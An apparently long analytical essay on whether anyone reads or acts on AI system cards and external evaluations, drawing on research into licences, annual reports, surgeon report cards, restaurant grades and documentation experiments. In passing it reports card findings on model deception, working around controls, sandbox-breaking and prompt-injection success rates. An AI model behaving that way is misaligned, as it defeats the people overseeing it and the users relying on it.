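# Who Uses AI System Cards and Third-Party Evaluation Reports

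## What the documents are, whom they address, and what counts as use

A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports what a system can do, how it tested the system, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually publish one when they release a major model. Many cards also report external evaluations, which are tests run by an outside body at the developer's request or with its agreement. Developers present these documents as information for people such as customers, regulators and the public. It is much less clear whether those people read them, or whether anyone decides anything differently as a result. Reading a card usually leaves no public trace, so any search for evidence has to start from what the documents contain and what would count as using them.

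### A card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a reasonable specimen. The two names cover one model. Fable is the general release, with extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity; Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted customers. The card runs to 212 numbered pages. A four-page executive summary and five pages of contents come first, and the rest divides up like this:

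| Part | Pages | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, versions tested, outside testers |
| Catastrophic-risk evaluations | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, harm from the model acting against its developer's intentions |
| Cyber | 14 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, strength of the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Responses to harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias |
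| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, attacks through hidden instructions |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Deception, dishonesty, working around controls |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores on tests of coding, science, office work and so on |
| Appendix | 7 | Interview questions, a list of blocked websites |

In one test, for example, Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence develop attack scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave it a median score of 2, and one chemist gave it 0. From this and other tests, Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of its threshold for replacing rare experts. A reader can follow the scores, but getting from them to the verdict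 takes judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that he could not tell from the next card in the series what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

The system card is also only part of what Anthropic publishes on risk. A separate risk report assesses all the company's models, and the system card explains how the new model changes that assessment. Anyone who wants the reasoning behind the overall level of risk needs to read both.

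### From two pages to three hundred

System cards grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in 2019) proposed that every released model carry a record of one to two pages. The concern was narrow systems whose faults came to light only after people were using them, such as face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women. The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Results should be broken down by group, and by combinations of groups, so that a good average can't hide a bad result for, say, older women. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the part on out-of-scope uses.

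A model card describes one model, but products often combine several. Meta made this argument when it introduced "system cards" in February 2022, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a chapter of a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. The same image classifier, for instance, might help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. OpenAI attached a system card to its GPT-4 report in March 2023, and argued in comments to NTIA that a system's effects depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as on the model. Companies have not used the two names consistently. Anthropic promised in *Model reporting and information sharing* to issue "model cards" with all future releases, but it now issues system cards.

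Anthropic's cards show the growth in length most clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has 123 numbered pages. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, put that at nearly three times the length of the card for the company's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, reaches page 317 in its revised version. The growth has not been steady, since the September card has only 212 pages.

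Cards vary in length as much between developers as between years. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 card ran to about 60 pages, while the model card for Google's PaLM 2 took up three pages of a technical paper (91 to 93). The gap has not closed. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's July 2026 card "a light read" by his standards and said it lacked many things he was used to finding in Anthropic's. This is one reader's judgment, though he reads many cards. Length also doesn't measure disclosure very well. NTIA pointed out that OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware or training method in its long GPT-4 report.

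Cards have changed in purpose as well as length, and the change in purpose probably matters more for who can use them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to help readers decide whether a model suited a particular job. Much of a frontier card now defends the developer's decision to release the model with a given set of safeguards. The Fable 5.1 card has no chapter on intended use, which had its own section in the 2018 proposal; Anthropic refers readers to its Usage Policy instead. A hospital or a bank can still find relevant results, but it has to work out how they apply to its own case.

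### Tests by outsiders

In an external evaluation, outsiders get access to the model, sometimes in an early version, and test it themselves. A test that outsiders designed but the developer ran does not count. Most of the tests in the Fable 5.1 card are Anthropic's own, including some that use tasks partner firms helped write.

The testers are mostly government institutes, nonprofits and specialist firms. For Anthropic's November 2026 model, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, along with Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that studies how far models can work on their own. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, and donors fund METR. METR has said it takes no fee from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.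 Commercial firms normally charge the developer. In the introductory note on external testing in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic thanks its testers but does not mention payment.

Published accounts of third-party tests vary widely in detail. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote four sentences about the joint testing by the US and UK institutes, naming the testers and the subjects they covered but giving no findings. A year later, the Fable 5 card had four subsections on work by the UK institute alone and another on tests by the firm Andon Labs. Sometimes the tester also publishes its own report. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR published one that included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. The card for that model also has a subsection on METR's tests.

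When an outside evaluator publishes its own report, readers can check the developer's summary against it. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and the next day corrected the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. The error appears innocent, but a reader who had only the card on the first day could not have spotted it.

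### Who is supposed to read them

Nominal readers are the people an author claims to write for, or whom a law assumes will read. Mitchell and colleagues listed theirs, from software developers to "impacted individuals". Frontier developers tend to be vaguer. Anthropic names no intended reader in the executive summary or introduction of the Fable 5.1 card. OpenAI introduces its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as "a detailed report of the work we did", which doesn't specify an audience. Anthropic is slightly more specific on its policy page, where it says such disclosures "allow oversight into a model's development and suitability for a particular use", which implies that the readers include an overseer and a buyer.

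The companies and groups that sent comments to NTIA were more specific, and they disagreed. Their answers and the 2018 list together give a fair list of readers. The right-hand column gives examples of decisions each reader could make using a card.

| Nominal reader | Who names them | A decision the card could inform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation adopting a model | Mitchell and colleagues | Which of two models to license |
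| Software developer building on a model | Mitchell and colleagues | Whether a person must approve the model's actions |
| Regulator | Mozilla and Google DeepMind, to NTIA | Whether to open an inquiry or demand more records |
| Outside expert | Association for Computing Machinery, to NTIA | Which result to try to reproduce |
| The "average person" | US Chamber of Commerce, to NTIA | Whether to trust the model with a medical question |
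| Person affected by a model's output | Mitchell and colleagues | Whether to contest a decision |
| The developer itself | Anthropic, in the Opus 4 card | What to fix before the next release |

The 2018 list omits investors and insurers, though someone deciding whether to buy a developer's shares, or what to charge for a liability policy, could use the incidents and risk ratings in a card. The last row differs from the others because it concerns a card's effect on the company that writes it. Anthropic gives "continuous improvement of our safety processes" as one reason for documenting its results, and a company might change its conduct because it has to write a card, even if nobody outside reads it. Showing that effect takes different evidence from showing that readers use the card.

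One document is unlikely to serve everybody in the table. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long cards, though important, "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises a similar concern that the shorter form may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Anthropic (2026) seems to accept some of this, since its Transparency Hub condenses each card into a plain-language summary, which it calls "accessible highlights".

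Some of the most influential readers get more than the public card. Before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's chief executive and board received an internal capabilities report with the highest scores from any version of the model. The company also promised the US and UK institutes a minimally redacted copy. An official at one of those institutes who acted on Anthropic's disclosures might therefore not have used the public card at all.

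### What counts as use

A document affects a decision only if a reader obtains it, opens it, understands the relevant part, and acts on it. People drop out at each step, and evidence about one step is poor evidence about the next. A download count, for example, shows only that people obtained a file. Evidence of action can also be poor evidence about the earlier steps. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, reports that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models, but this does not show how much of a card anybody read or understood.

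Even a careful reader can be misled by an error in a system card. When Anthropic released the Fable 5 card on June 9, 2026, the two-page executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low", a separate rating on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25, but until then anyone who read only the summary would have got the wrong rating.

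A buyer may act on a card's contents without ever obtaining the card if an intermediary, such as a journalist or an analyst, reads and summarizes it. Language models can now do some of this work too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz found that Fable's safeguards stopped him from asking Fable about its own card, but that an older Claude model "did a fine job".

Acting is the hardest step to define. In the 1970s, researchers who studied government evaluations found that officials seldom based a decision directly on the studies they had commissioned. The American sociologist Carol Weiss argued that direct influence on a decision was too narrow a test of use. In a 1979 article she distinguished seven meanings of "using" research, including solving a defined problem, supporting a position already taken, and gradually changing how officials think, which she called enlightenment. Later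 writers reduced the list to three kinds. In instrumental use, a reader decides differently because of what the document contains. In conceptual use, the document changes how the reader understands the matter, but no single decision can be traced to it. In symbolic use, the reader cites the document, or merely its existence, to justify a decision made on other grounds.

A company that wants an AI agent to handle its incoming email might be choosing between two Anthropic models, the small, fast Claude Haiku 5.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the agent obeys them. In tests that Anthropic summarises from its system cards, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 7.1% chance of success against Haiku and 1.0% against Opus.

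Suppose the purchasing manager was about to sign for Haiku, but reads those figures and signs for Opus instead. This is instrumental use, because without the card the company would have bought Haiku. It would count as instrumental even if the company had misread the card. Most of Haiku's weakness was in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, for which the figure was 24.4%, compared with 0.2% in coding. A company that wanted an agent only for coding, and paid more for Opus because of the 7.1%, would have misread the card.

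Suppose the manager buys Haiku anyway because of its price, but has learned from the card that an email can contain instructions that an AI agent will follow. Over the next year, the manager starts asking other vendors about this risk, and the company tightens its rules for agents. This is conceptual use, and nobody could name a specific decision that the card changed.

Alternatively, suppose the company had already chosen Opus before anyone looked at a card, because an existing contract covered it. An auditor asks for a justification, and the manager pastes the 1.0% from the card into the purchasing file. This use is symbolic, but the file is identical to the one from the instrumental case. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the company would have bought without the card, which purchasing files do not usually show.

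## What theory and older disclosure rules predict

Governments required companies, hospitals and restaurants to publish information about themselves long before system cards existed. The United States has required accurate food labels since 1906. Researchers have studied some of these rules in enough detail to show who read the disclosures and what changed afterwards. They disagree about why some disclosures work and others fail, and four of their explanations lead to different predictions for system cards.

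### Readers who use a disclosure and readers who can't

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) gives the most hopeful account of disclosure. It concludes from eight American disclosure systems, including nutrition labels and company accounts, that disclosure works when it fits into a decision somebody is already making. For the policy to succeed, the paper argues, readers must change their decisions, and the company must then notice the change, understand the reason for it and improve its product.

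Users are likely to take in new information only if it seems worth having, they can understand it, and it reaches them in a usable form when and where they decide. They also need a real choice. Workplace labels on hazardous chemicals had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to. Even when information changes a choice, the new choice may not be better. A shopper might read a label and buy cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, which doesn't lower the risk of heart disease that the label was meant to reduce.

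On this account, a buyer might use system cards when choosing between models with comparable figures at hand. Someone who would have to look for the card on a developer's website is much less likely to use it. Comparable figures may be the harder condition to meet, because AI developers still choose most of their own tests. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to look for other tools when there are no agreed measures of the risk. The same researchers do not think disclosure policies normally succeed. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

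The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are far more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they blame the politics of passing such rules and the incentives of the companies that must comply for disclosure's failure, but most of all they blame the limits on what readers can do with the information. People make many decisions, each with its own documents, so even someone with the time and education to master one mortgage form can't read everything else that arrives that year. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of the pair's later book, Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

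If they are right, most of the people a system card is meant for will never open it, and most of those who do will miss the part that matters to them. Shortening the card wouldn't help much, because readers would still lack the background to judge the results and would still have other documents to read.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* accuses the two professors of ignoring the many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Another reply, *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success*, distinguishes static disclosures, which are meant to help people choose among existing products, from dynamic ones, which are meant to push sellers to make better products. A dynamic disclosure could succeed even if most buyers never looked at it.

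### Documents that matter without being read

The other two accounts don't depend on ordinary readers. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders regard them as proper. A school or firm with the expected departments, plans and procedures looks legitimate, which makes it easier to get money and support. But the formal rules often suit the actual work badly, so organisations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and discourage close inspection.

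Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't check the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. An organisation can then pass by keeping good records of its procedures. Power also described the opposite danger, where an organisation reshapes its work around whatever the auditors can measure.

Applied to AI, this account predicts that developers will publish cards because their rivals do and because governments expect it. Buyers and officials will ask whether a card exists but seldom what is in it, and most use will be symbolic. This can happen without dishonesty. Every number in a card could be accurate even if the developer settled the release date before anyone ran the tests.

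On the last account, a document can change what people do even if they never read it, and this could happen in at least three ways. The simplest is through intermediaries. Few Americans study the pollution data that factories have to publish, but environmental groups have used the data to rank factories and let people search the results by zip code. A handful of careful readers could do the same for system cards. Everyone who relied on them would then depend on what they chose to pass on, and Weil and colleagues warn that such groups may have their own agendas.

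The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that an action can reveal something about a person or firm if it costs the bad ones more than the good ones. This is called costly signalling. Suppose that looking careful is worth *B* to an AI developer, and that publishing a certain kind of evidence costs a careful developer *c* and a careless one *k*. If *c* < *B* < *k*, only careful developers will publish, so a buyer can tell that a developer is careful without reading what it published. Writing 200 pages probably costs both kinds of developer about the same, so length is a poor signal. Giving a strict outside tester free access and letting it publish whatever it finds is a better signal, because a careless developer has more to lose.

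This account is easy to confuse with the legitimacy account, since in both cases people react to a document they haven't read. The difference is whether publication separates careful developers from careless ones. If any developer can produce an acceptable card, publishing one may confer legitimacy, but readers can't infer from it how careful the developer is.

The remaining route is an author-side effect, in which having to produce the document changes what the producer does. Fung and colleagues report that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. The companies were acting on what they expected readers to do. This effect could fade if companies learned that nobody was reading, unless managers also cared about the results themselves. If system cards work this way, a developer will run tests or fix faults it would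 otherwise have ignored, because the results will be public.

### Licences and annual reports

The lowest readership figures are for software licences. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They used browsing logs, which show the pages a person visits and the time spent on each, so they didn't have to rely on what people remembered or said they would do. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small portion of it.

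The researchers wanted to test an argument that courts and legal scholars had used against regulation. According to this argument, most buyers don't read contracts, but a seller who can't tell readers from non-readers has to offer terms that satisfy the readers, so everyone benefits. The number of readers needed depends on the seller's profit per copy and the cost of better terms. Suppose a seller earns *m* on each copy, a fairer term would cost *c* per copy, and a share *f* of customers will walk away without it. The seller earns *m* − *c* per customer by offering the term and (1 − *f*)*m* by withholding it, so offering it pays only if *fm* is greater than *c*. If the seller earns $50 a copy and 0.2% of customers read the licence, it will spend at most 10 cents a copy to keep them.

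That is a simplified version, but Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen reached a similar conclusion in their 2009 draft, which used a slightly smaller sample. They estimated the cost of offering one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support, and found that sellers would have done better to lose every reader than to offer it. This would probably still have been true with ten or even a hundred times as many readers. But they note that a seller worried about its reputation might offer fair terms anyway.

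Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that making licences more prominent attracted hardly any more readers, and that the people who read them were equally likely to buy whatever the terms were. This is good evidence for the pessimists' view of disclosure, and some evidence against a crude version of the idea that good timing is enough to make disclosure work.

Company annual reports also get few readers, even though investors have money at stake and many are professionals. American companies file these reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them in an online database, EDGAR. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, counted requests in the database's server logs from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after filing. *Who Reads Financial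 Reports?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2018) reports that this figure covers the filing day and the day after, and that the median company had nine requests on the filing day. Companies without publicly traded shares had almost as many requests as those with them, which suggests that most of the readers may not have been deciding which shares to buy.

Loughran and McDonald conclude that investors generally don't do fundamental research on stocks. The logs are stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that few people fetch the original document from the official source when it comes out. An investor might get the same report from the company's website or a data service, and one download could supply a whole team. More importantly, a small number of readers can move share prices, and nine could be enough if they control enough money. If a fund manager finds a problem on page 90 and sells a large holding,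 the price may fall for everybody, including people who have never opened an annual report.

Some readers of disclosures are computer programs. An article on the same research, *How much is too much, how little is too little?*, reports that requests from programs had spiked since 2008 while those from individual investors stayed flat. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* presents evidence that firms with more machine readers prepare filings that are easier for software to process, and avoid words that algorithms count as negative. This is an author-side effect, but not the one regulators wanted. Language models already read system cards for people, so developers could have a similar reason to write with those models in mind.

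### Surgeons' report cards

Heart surgery is a test case with expert readers and very high stakes. In 1992 Pennsylvania began publishing a guide to death rates from bypass operations for each hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The obvious users were cardiologists, who recommend surgeons to patients. In 1995 the physicians Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed a random half of the state's cardiologists and heart surgeons. Of the cardiologists, 82% knew about the guide, but 87% said it had little or no influence on their recommendations. Hardly any discussed it with more than a tenth of their bypass patients.

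Patients didn't use the guide much on their own either. For *Use of Public Performance Reports*, Schneider and Epstein (1998) interviewed 474 people who had had heart surgery in the state, and only 20% were aware of it.

*Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) found similarly limited use among cardiologists in New York, where such reports had been public for two decades. Of those surveyed, 94% knew about the reports and 25% said they had a moderate or substantial influence on referrals, but 71% had not discussed them with a single patient. The earlier survey covered a different state, so comparing the two doesn't cleanly measure change over time.

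Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because cardiologists can understand a death rate. Many of the Pennsylvania doctors distrusted the figures. Asked about the most important limitations, 79% cited inadequate adjustment for how ill patients were, and 78% cited the absence of any measure of quality besides deaths. The doctors may also have already known most of what the figures showed, which is a good reason for an expert to ignore a document. *Public release of hospital quality data for referral practices in Germany* describes a study by another researcher named Epstein, who found that bypass patients were less likely to end up with high-mortality surgeons even where there were no report cards.

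These surveys rely on doctors' own accounts, and studies of actual referrals have found more mixed results. The review *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* lists a New York study in which a higher death rate lowered a surgeon's odds of being chosen by 7 to 8%, and a Pennsylvania study that found no effect. So the reports may have influenced some doctors who didn't notice or didn't want to admit it.

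Kolstad (2013) separated two reasons Pennsylvania surgeons might improve after the reports came out: losing patients to better-rated colleagues, and learning how they compared. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to information that was new to them and had no bearing on patient demand as they did to profit. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the reports barely affected demand, but risk-adjusted death rates fell significantly. The reports therefore appear to have improved surgeons' results, even though the cardiologist surveys make them look like a failure.

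In Schneider and Epstein's 1995 survey, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients in response to public reporting, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for these patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review that did not formally grade the evidence, still describes the benefits as modest and the avoidance of risky cases as a concern. An AI developer could similarly drop a test on which its model performs badly.

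### Restaurant grades

The standard example of disclosure that works is the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later the county began grading restaurants A, B or C based on inspections it had been carrying out for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales-tax records. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%. This could have meant cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions and estimated that the grades cut admissions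 for food-related illness by 20%.

The estimate rests on a comparison between Los Angeles and the rest of California:

(Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before)

Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state cancels out any statewide change in illness. The researchers also used digestive illnesses unrelated to food as a second comparison, to detect general changes in hospital admissions. But the method works only if Los Angeles and the rest of the state would have followed similar trends without the grades.

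Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that they would not have. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California a few years earlier, and admissions were already falling from a peak in 1994. The original illness data started in 1995 and missed the peak. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same "effect". The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and let food-related and other illnesses follow separate trends.

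Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in a reply under the same title, but their checks found no significant decline relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reports that adding two earlier years of data leaves no evidence of an effect on admissions. The critics have the stronger case. Such spillovers are possible, but they would also undermine the original comparison with the rest of California.

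Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the revenue result still stands and shows that diners responded to the grades. The inspection scores are now harder to interpret, because the fall in illness was the main reason to believe that kitchens had become cleaner rather than inspectors more lenient. This also matters for the theory, since Ho and colleagues call the Los Angeles study the cornerstone of Fung, Graham and Weil's synthesis. Diners' use of a simple grade at the door still fits that account well, but the expected health benefit no longer has good support.

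Restaurant grades also provide evidence about signalling. If customers can trust a grade, the best restaurants should post theirs, then the next best should post to avoid being taken for the worst, and so on until only the worst don't post. In some cities in Los Angeles County, posting was voluntary for several months, and Jin and Leslie found only small differences in hygiene scores between voluntary and compulsory posting, though restaurants there may have expected posting to become compulsory. Bederson, Jin and colleagues report in *Incomplete Disclosure* that when Maricopa County in Arizona made grades voluntary in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Among A-grade restaurants, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. A missing or thin system card is therefore not reliable evidence that a developer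 has something to hide.

### How far these cases carry over

No single feature separates the disclosures that changed behaviour from those that did not. Restaurant grades were short, comparable and visible when diners were choosing, and diners could easily go elsewhere. Software licences had only one of these advantages, which was that shoppers could get to them before paying, and making them more prominent had almost no effect. Surgeons' death rates were comparable and easy to understand, but the doctors who could have used them distrusted them or already had a view. A disclosure seems to need both a convenient form and new information that the reader believes. Surgeons changed for a different reason, because they learned something about themselves from the figures.

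The restaurant case applies least to system cards, which are long technical documents with no equivalent of the letter grade in a restaurant's window. Creating one would be hard without agreement on which risks count and how to measure them. At most, the restaurant evidence suggests that a short rating from a trusted body could influence buyers, but it doesn't show whether the rated systems would become safer.

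The licence figures are probably a reasonable guide to how few ordinary chatbot users will read a system card, but they are too pessimistic for a bank that is about to spend millions on a model and can assign someone to read the card. For an AI developer, the *f* in the licence calculation should be the share of revenue that depends on readers, and one large customer could account for more of that revenue than thousands of individuals.

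Annual reports are the closest match to system cards in form because they are long, technical and read by professionals. But the law standardises much of their content and punishes false statements, and one reader's discovery can affect other investors through the share price. Customers choosing a model have no such price to look at, so an expert who finds a serious problem in a system card has to tell people about it. This makes intermediaries more important for cards than for company accounts.

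The evidence on cardiologists is the best guide to how expert readers may treat system cards. It suggests that nearly everyone in a field can know about a document while few act on it, so a survey showing that buyers have heard of system cards would be weak evidence that they use them. It also suggests that experts may prefer their own sources. A company can try a model on its own work for a week, just as a cardiologist can see how a surgeon's patients recover.

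In Kolstad's study, the state wrote the reports on surgeons, and the comparison with colleagues was new information to them. A developer usually knows its own test results before it publishes them, so the same mechanism should be stronger for external evaluations, or for comparisons across developers, than for the developer's own tests. Still, having to fill in a card might prompt a developer to run tests whose results it doesn't already know.

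Telling the accounts apart would require more specific observations than low readership. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect it, but cards could equally be going unread because they exist for show, or because a few intermediaries read them for everyone else.

| Account | Observation that would favour it | Observation that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure works when it fits a decision | Buyers who see comparable card figures while choosing pick different models from similar buyers who don't | Buyers see such figures at the right moment, understand them, and choose as before |
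| Readers lack time and skill | People open a card but miss or misread the result relevant to them, even in a short version | Ordinary buyers find the relevant result and apply it correctly |
| Cards confer legitimacy while practice stays separate | Buyers and officials check only that a card exists, and bad results don't alter releases | A developer delays or restricts a model because of a result that it then reports in the card |
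| Unread influence: intermediaries | A decision-maker changes course because of a journalist's or analyst's digest of a card | Digests circulate widely, but their readers decide as they would have anyway |
| Unread influence: costly signalling | Careful developers accept strict outside tests that careless ones avoid, and buyers reward them for it | Careful and careless developers publish equally impressive documents |
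| Unread influence: author-side effects | Internal records show a developer adding a test or fixing a fault because it would have to publish the result | Testing and safeguards stay the same when a developer starts or stops publishing |

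## Experiments: does the form of a document change what readers do with it?

Software licences and restaurant grades differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. An experiment can keep the decision the same and change only the document. Several research groups have tried this with AI documentation, but none tested a document nearly as long as a frontier system card.

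### A short card against a longer report

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Impact Assessment Card*. They designed a card that describes an AI system's purpose, legal risk level, data and benefits, and has a table pairing risks with ways to reduce them. They compared the card with an impact assessment report that covered the same points in more detail.

The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each person did one task with the card and another with the report. The tasks were about two hypothetical supermarket systems, a checkout that identifies customers by their faces and a camera that reads licence plates in the car park. After reading, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. The professionals advised an ethics committee on whether to adopt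 the system, while members of the public thanked the store for it or asked for its removal, and explained why.

Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which document the writer had used. They looked for an understanding of how the system would be used, a clear recommendation, relevant risks, ways to reduce those risks, and clear writing. A score of 3, for example, required at least two risks and two ways of dealing with them. The raters agreed 85% of the time and settled their disagreements through discussion.

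| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

These differences are large. The standard deviation of the scores was about one point, so the card improved the average email by roughly one standard deviation. Members of the public with the card did better than developers with the report. But the card did not narrow the gap between the two groups, although it was partly meant to help people without technical expertise. Developers led the public by 0.26 points with the report and by 0.61 with the card.

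The scoring probably favoured the card somewhat. Emails scored higher if they matched risks with remedies, which the card already set out side by side. There was no correct recommendation, so a high score meant a well-argued email, not necessarily a good decision. The researchers also measured time, usability, preference and what participants said had helped or hindered them, but none of these measures shows whether the card led anyone to a different verdict. The experiment is good evidence that people can find and use arguments more easily in a short, structured document, but not of instrumental use.

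The "long" report was also short for this field. Developers took less than eight minutes on average to read it and write the email, which is barely enough time to read the executive summary and contents pages of a 212-page system card.

Many professionals still preferred the report, and some participants thought the card was too simple for a complex decision. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one. If the same is true of system cards, a longer card could make people trust the AI more even though they learn less from the card.

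### Choosing between two models

Some of the same researchers tested a task closer to a purchase. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built a program that drafts a model's risk report from the cards of similar models and a database of real incidents. They saw a need for it because only 14% of the 450,000 model cards they collected from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had copied that text from other cards.

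In a first study, 50 developers used a RiskRAG report and the risk sections of an ordinary model card to write to a manager about adopting a model. Most (74%) preferred the RiskRAG report. The developers rated it higher for its range of risks and its advice on reducing them, but the differences in ease of understanding and relevance to the task were not statistically significant.

The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They first read brief descriptions of two models and chose one for a job such as turning speech into subtitles. They then read about a past incident, such as a transcription model inventing violent language, along with risk information on both models, and could change their choice. Everyone did this once with RiskRAG reports and once with the risk sections of the original cards.

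Most people changed their minds whichever document they read. Among developers, 82% did so with RiskRAG and 76% with the ordinary cards. Among designers, 70% did so with RiskRAG and 62% with the ordinary cards. In groups this small, the gaps amount to two or three people. Media professionals did not change their minds more often with RiskRAG.

The 76% doesn't isolate the effect of ordinary model cards on decisions, because participants had also just read about an incident. The researchers had also deliberately picked pairs of models with no clear winner, so it wouldn't have taken much to change someone's mind. Measuring the card's effect separately would require another group that read about the incident and reconsidered without seeing a card.

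Developers and designers explained their choices significantly better with RiskRAG, but the improvement for media professionals was not significant. The score for explanations was an average of the number of risks named, the number of remedies proposed and a quality rating. Unlike many model cards, RiskRAG reports give a remedy for each risk, so this experiment changed the document's content as well as its form. RiskRAG also wrongly listed creating false images as a risk of one model that could not create images.

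Developers and media professionals became less confident after they read the risk information. Confidence fell more with RiskRAG, and Rao and colleagues link the larger fall to more careful thinking, but the difference between the two documents was not statistically significant.

An older idea is to let readers try the model from within the card. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues first showed a mock-up to 10 experts, all of whom doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. The team then built a working version for a model that labels text as positive or negative. Readers could type their own sentences and see how well the model did on text about different groups of people.

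Of the 20 non-expert analysts who tried the interactive card, 18 found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. However, the analysts always saw the standard card first and then got a demonstration of the interactive one, so some of the advantage may have come from practice and help. Saying they would use the card also doesn't show that they would. One of the experts doubted that people on the job would read it, asking "how many people are going to read through all this in advance".

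### Downloads after a better card

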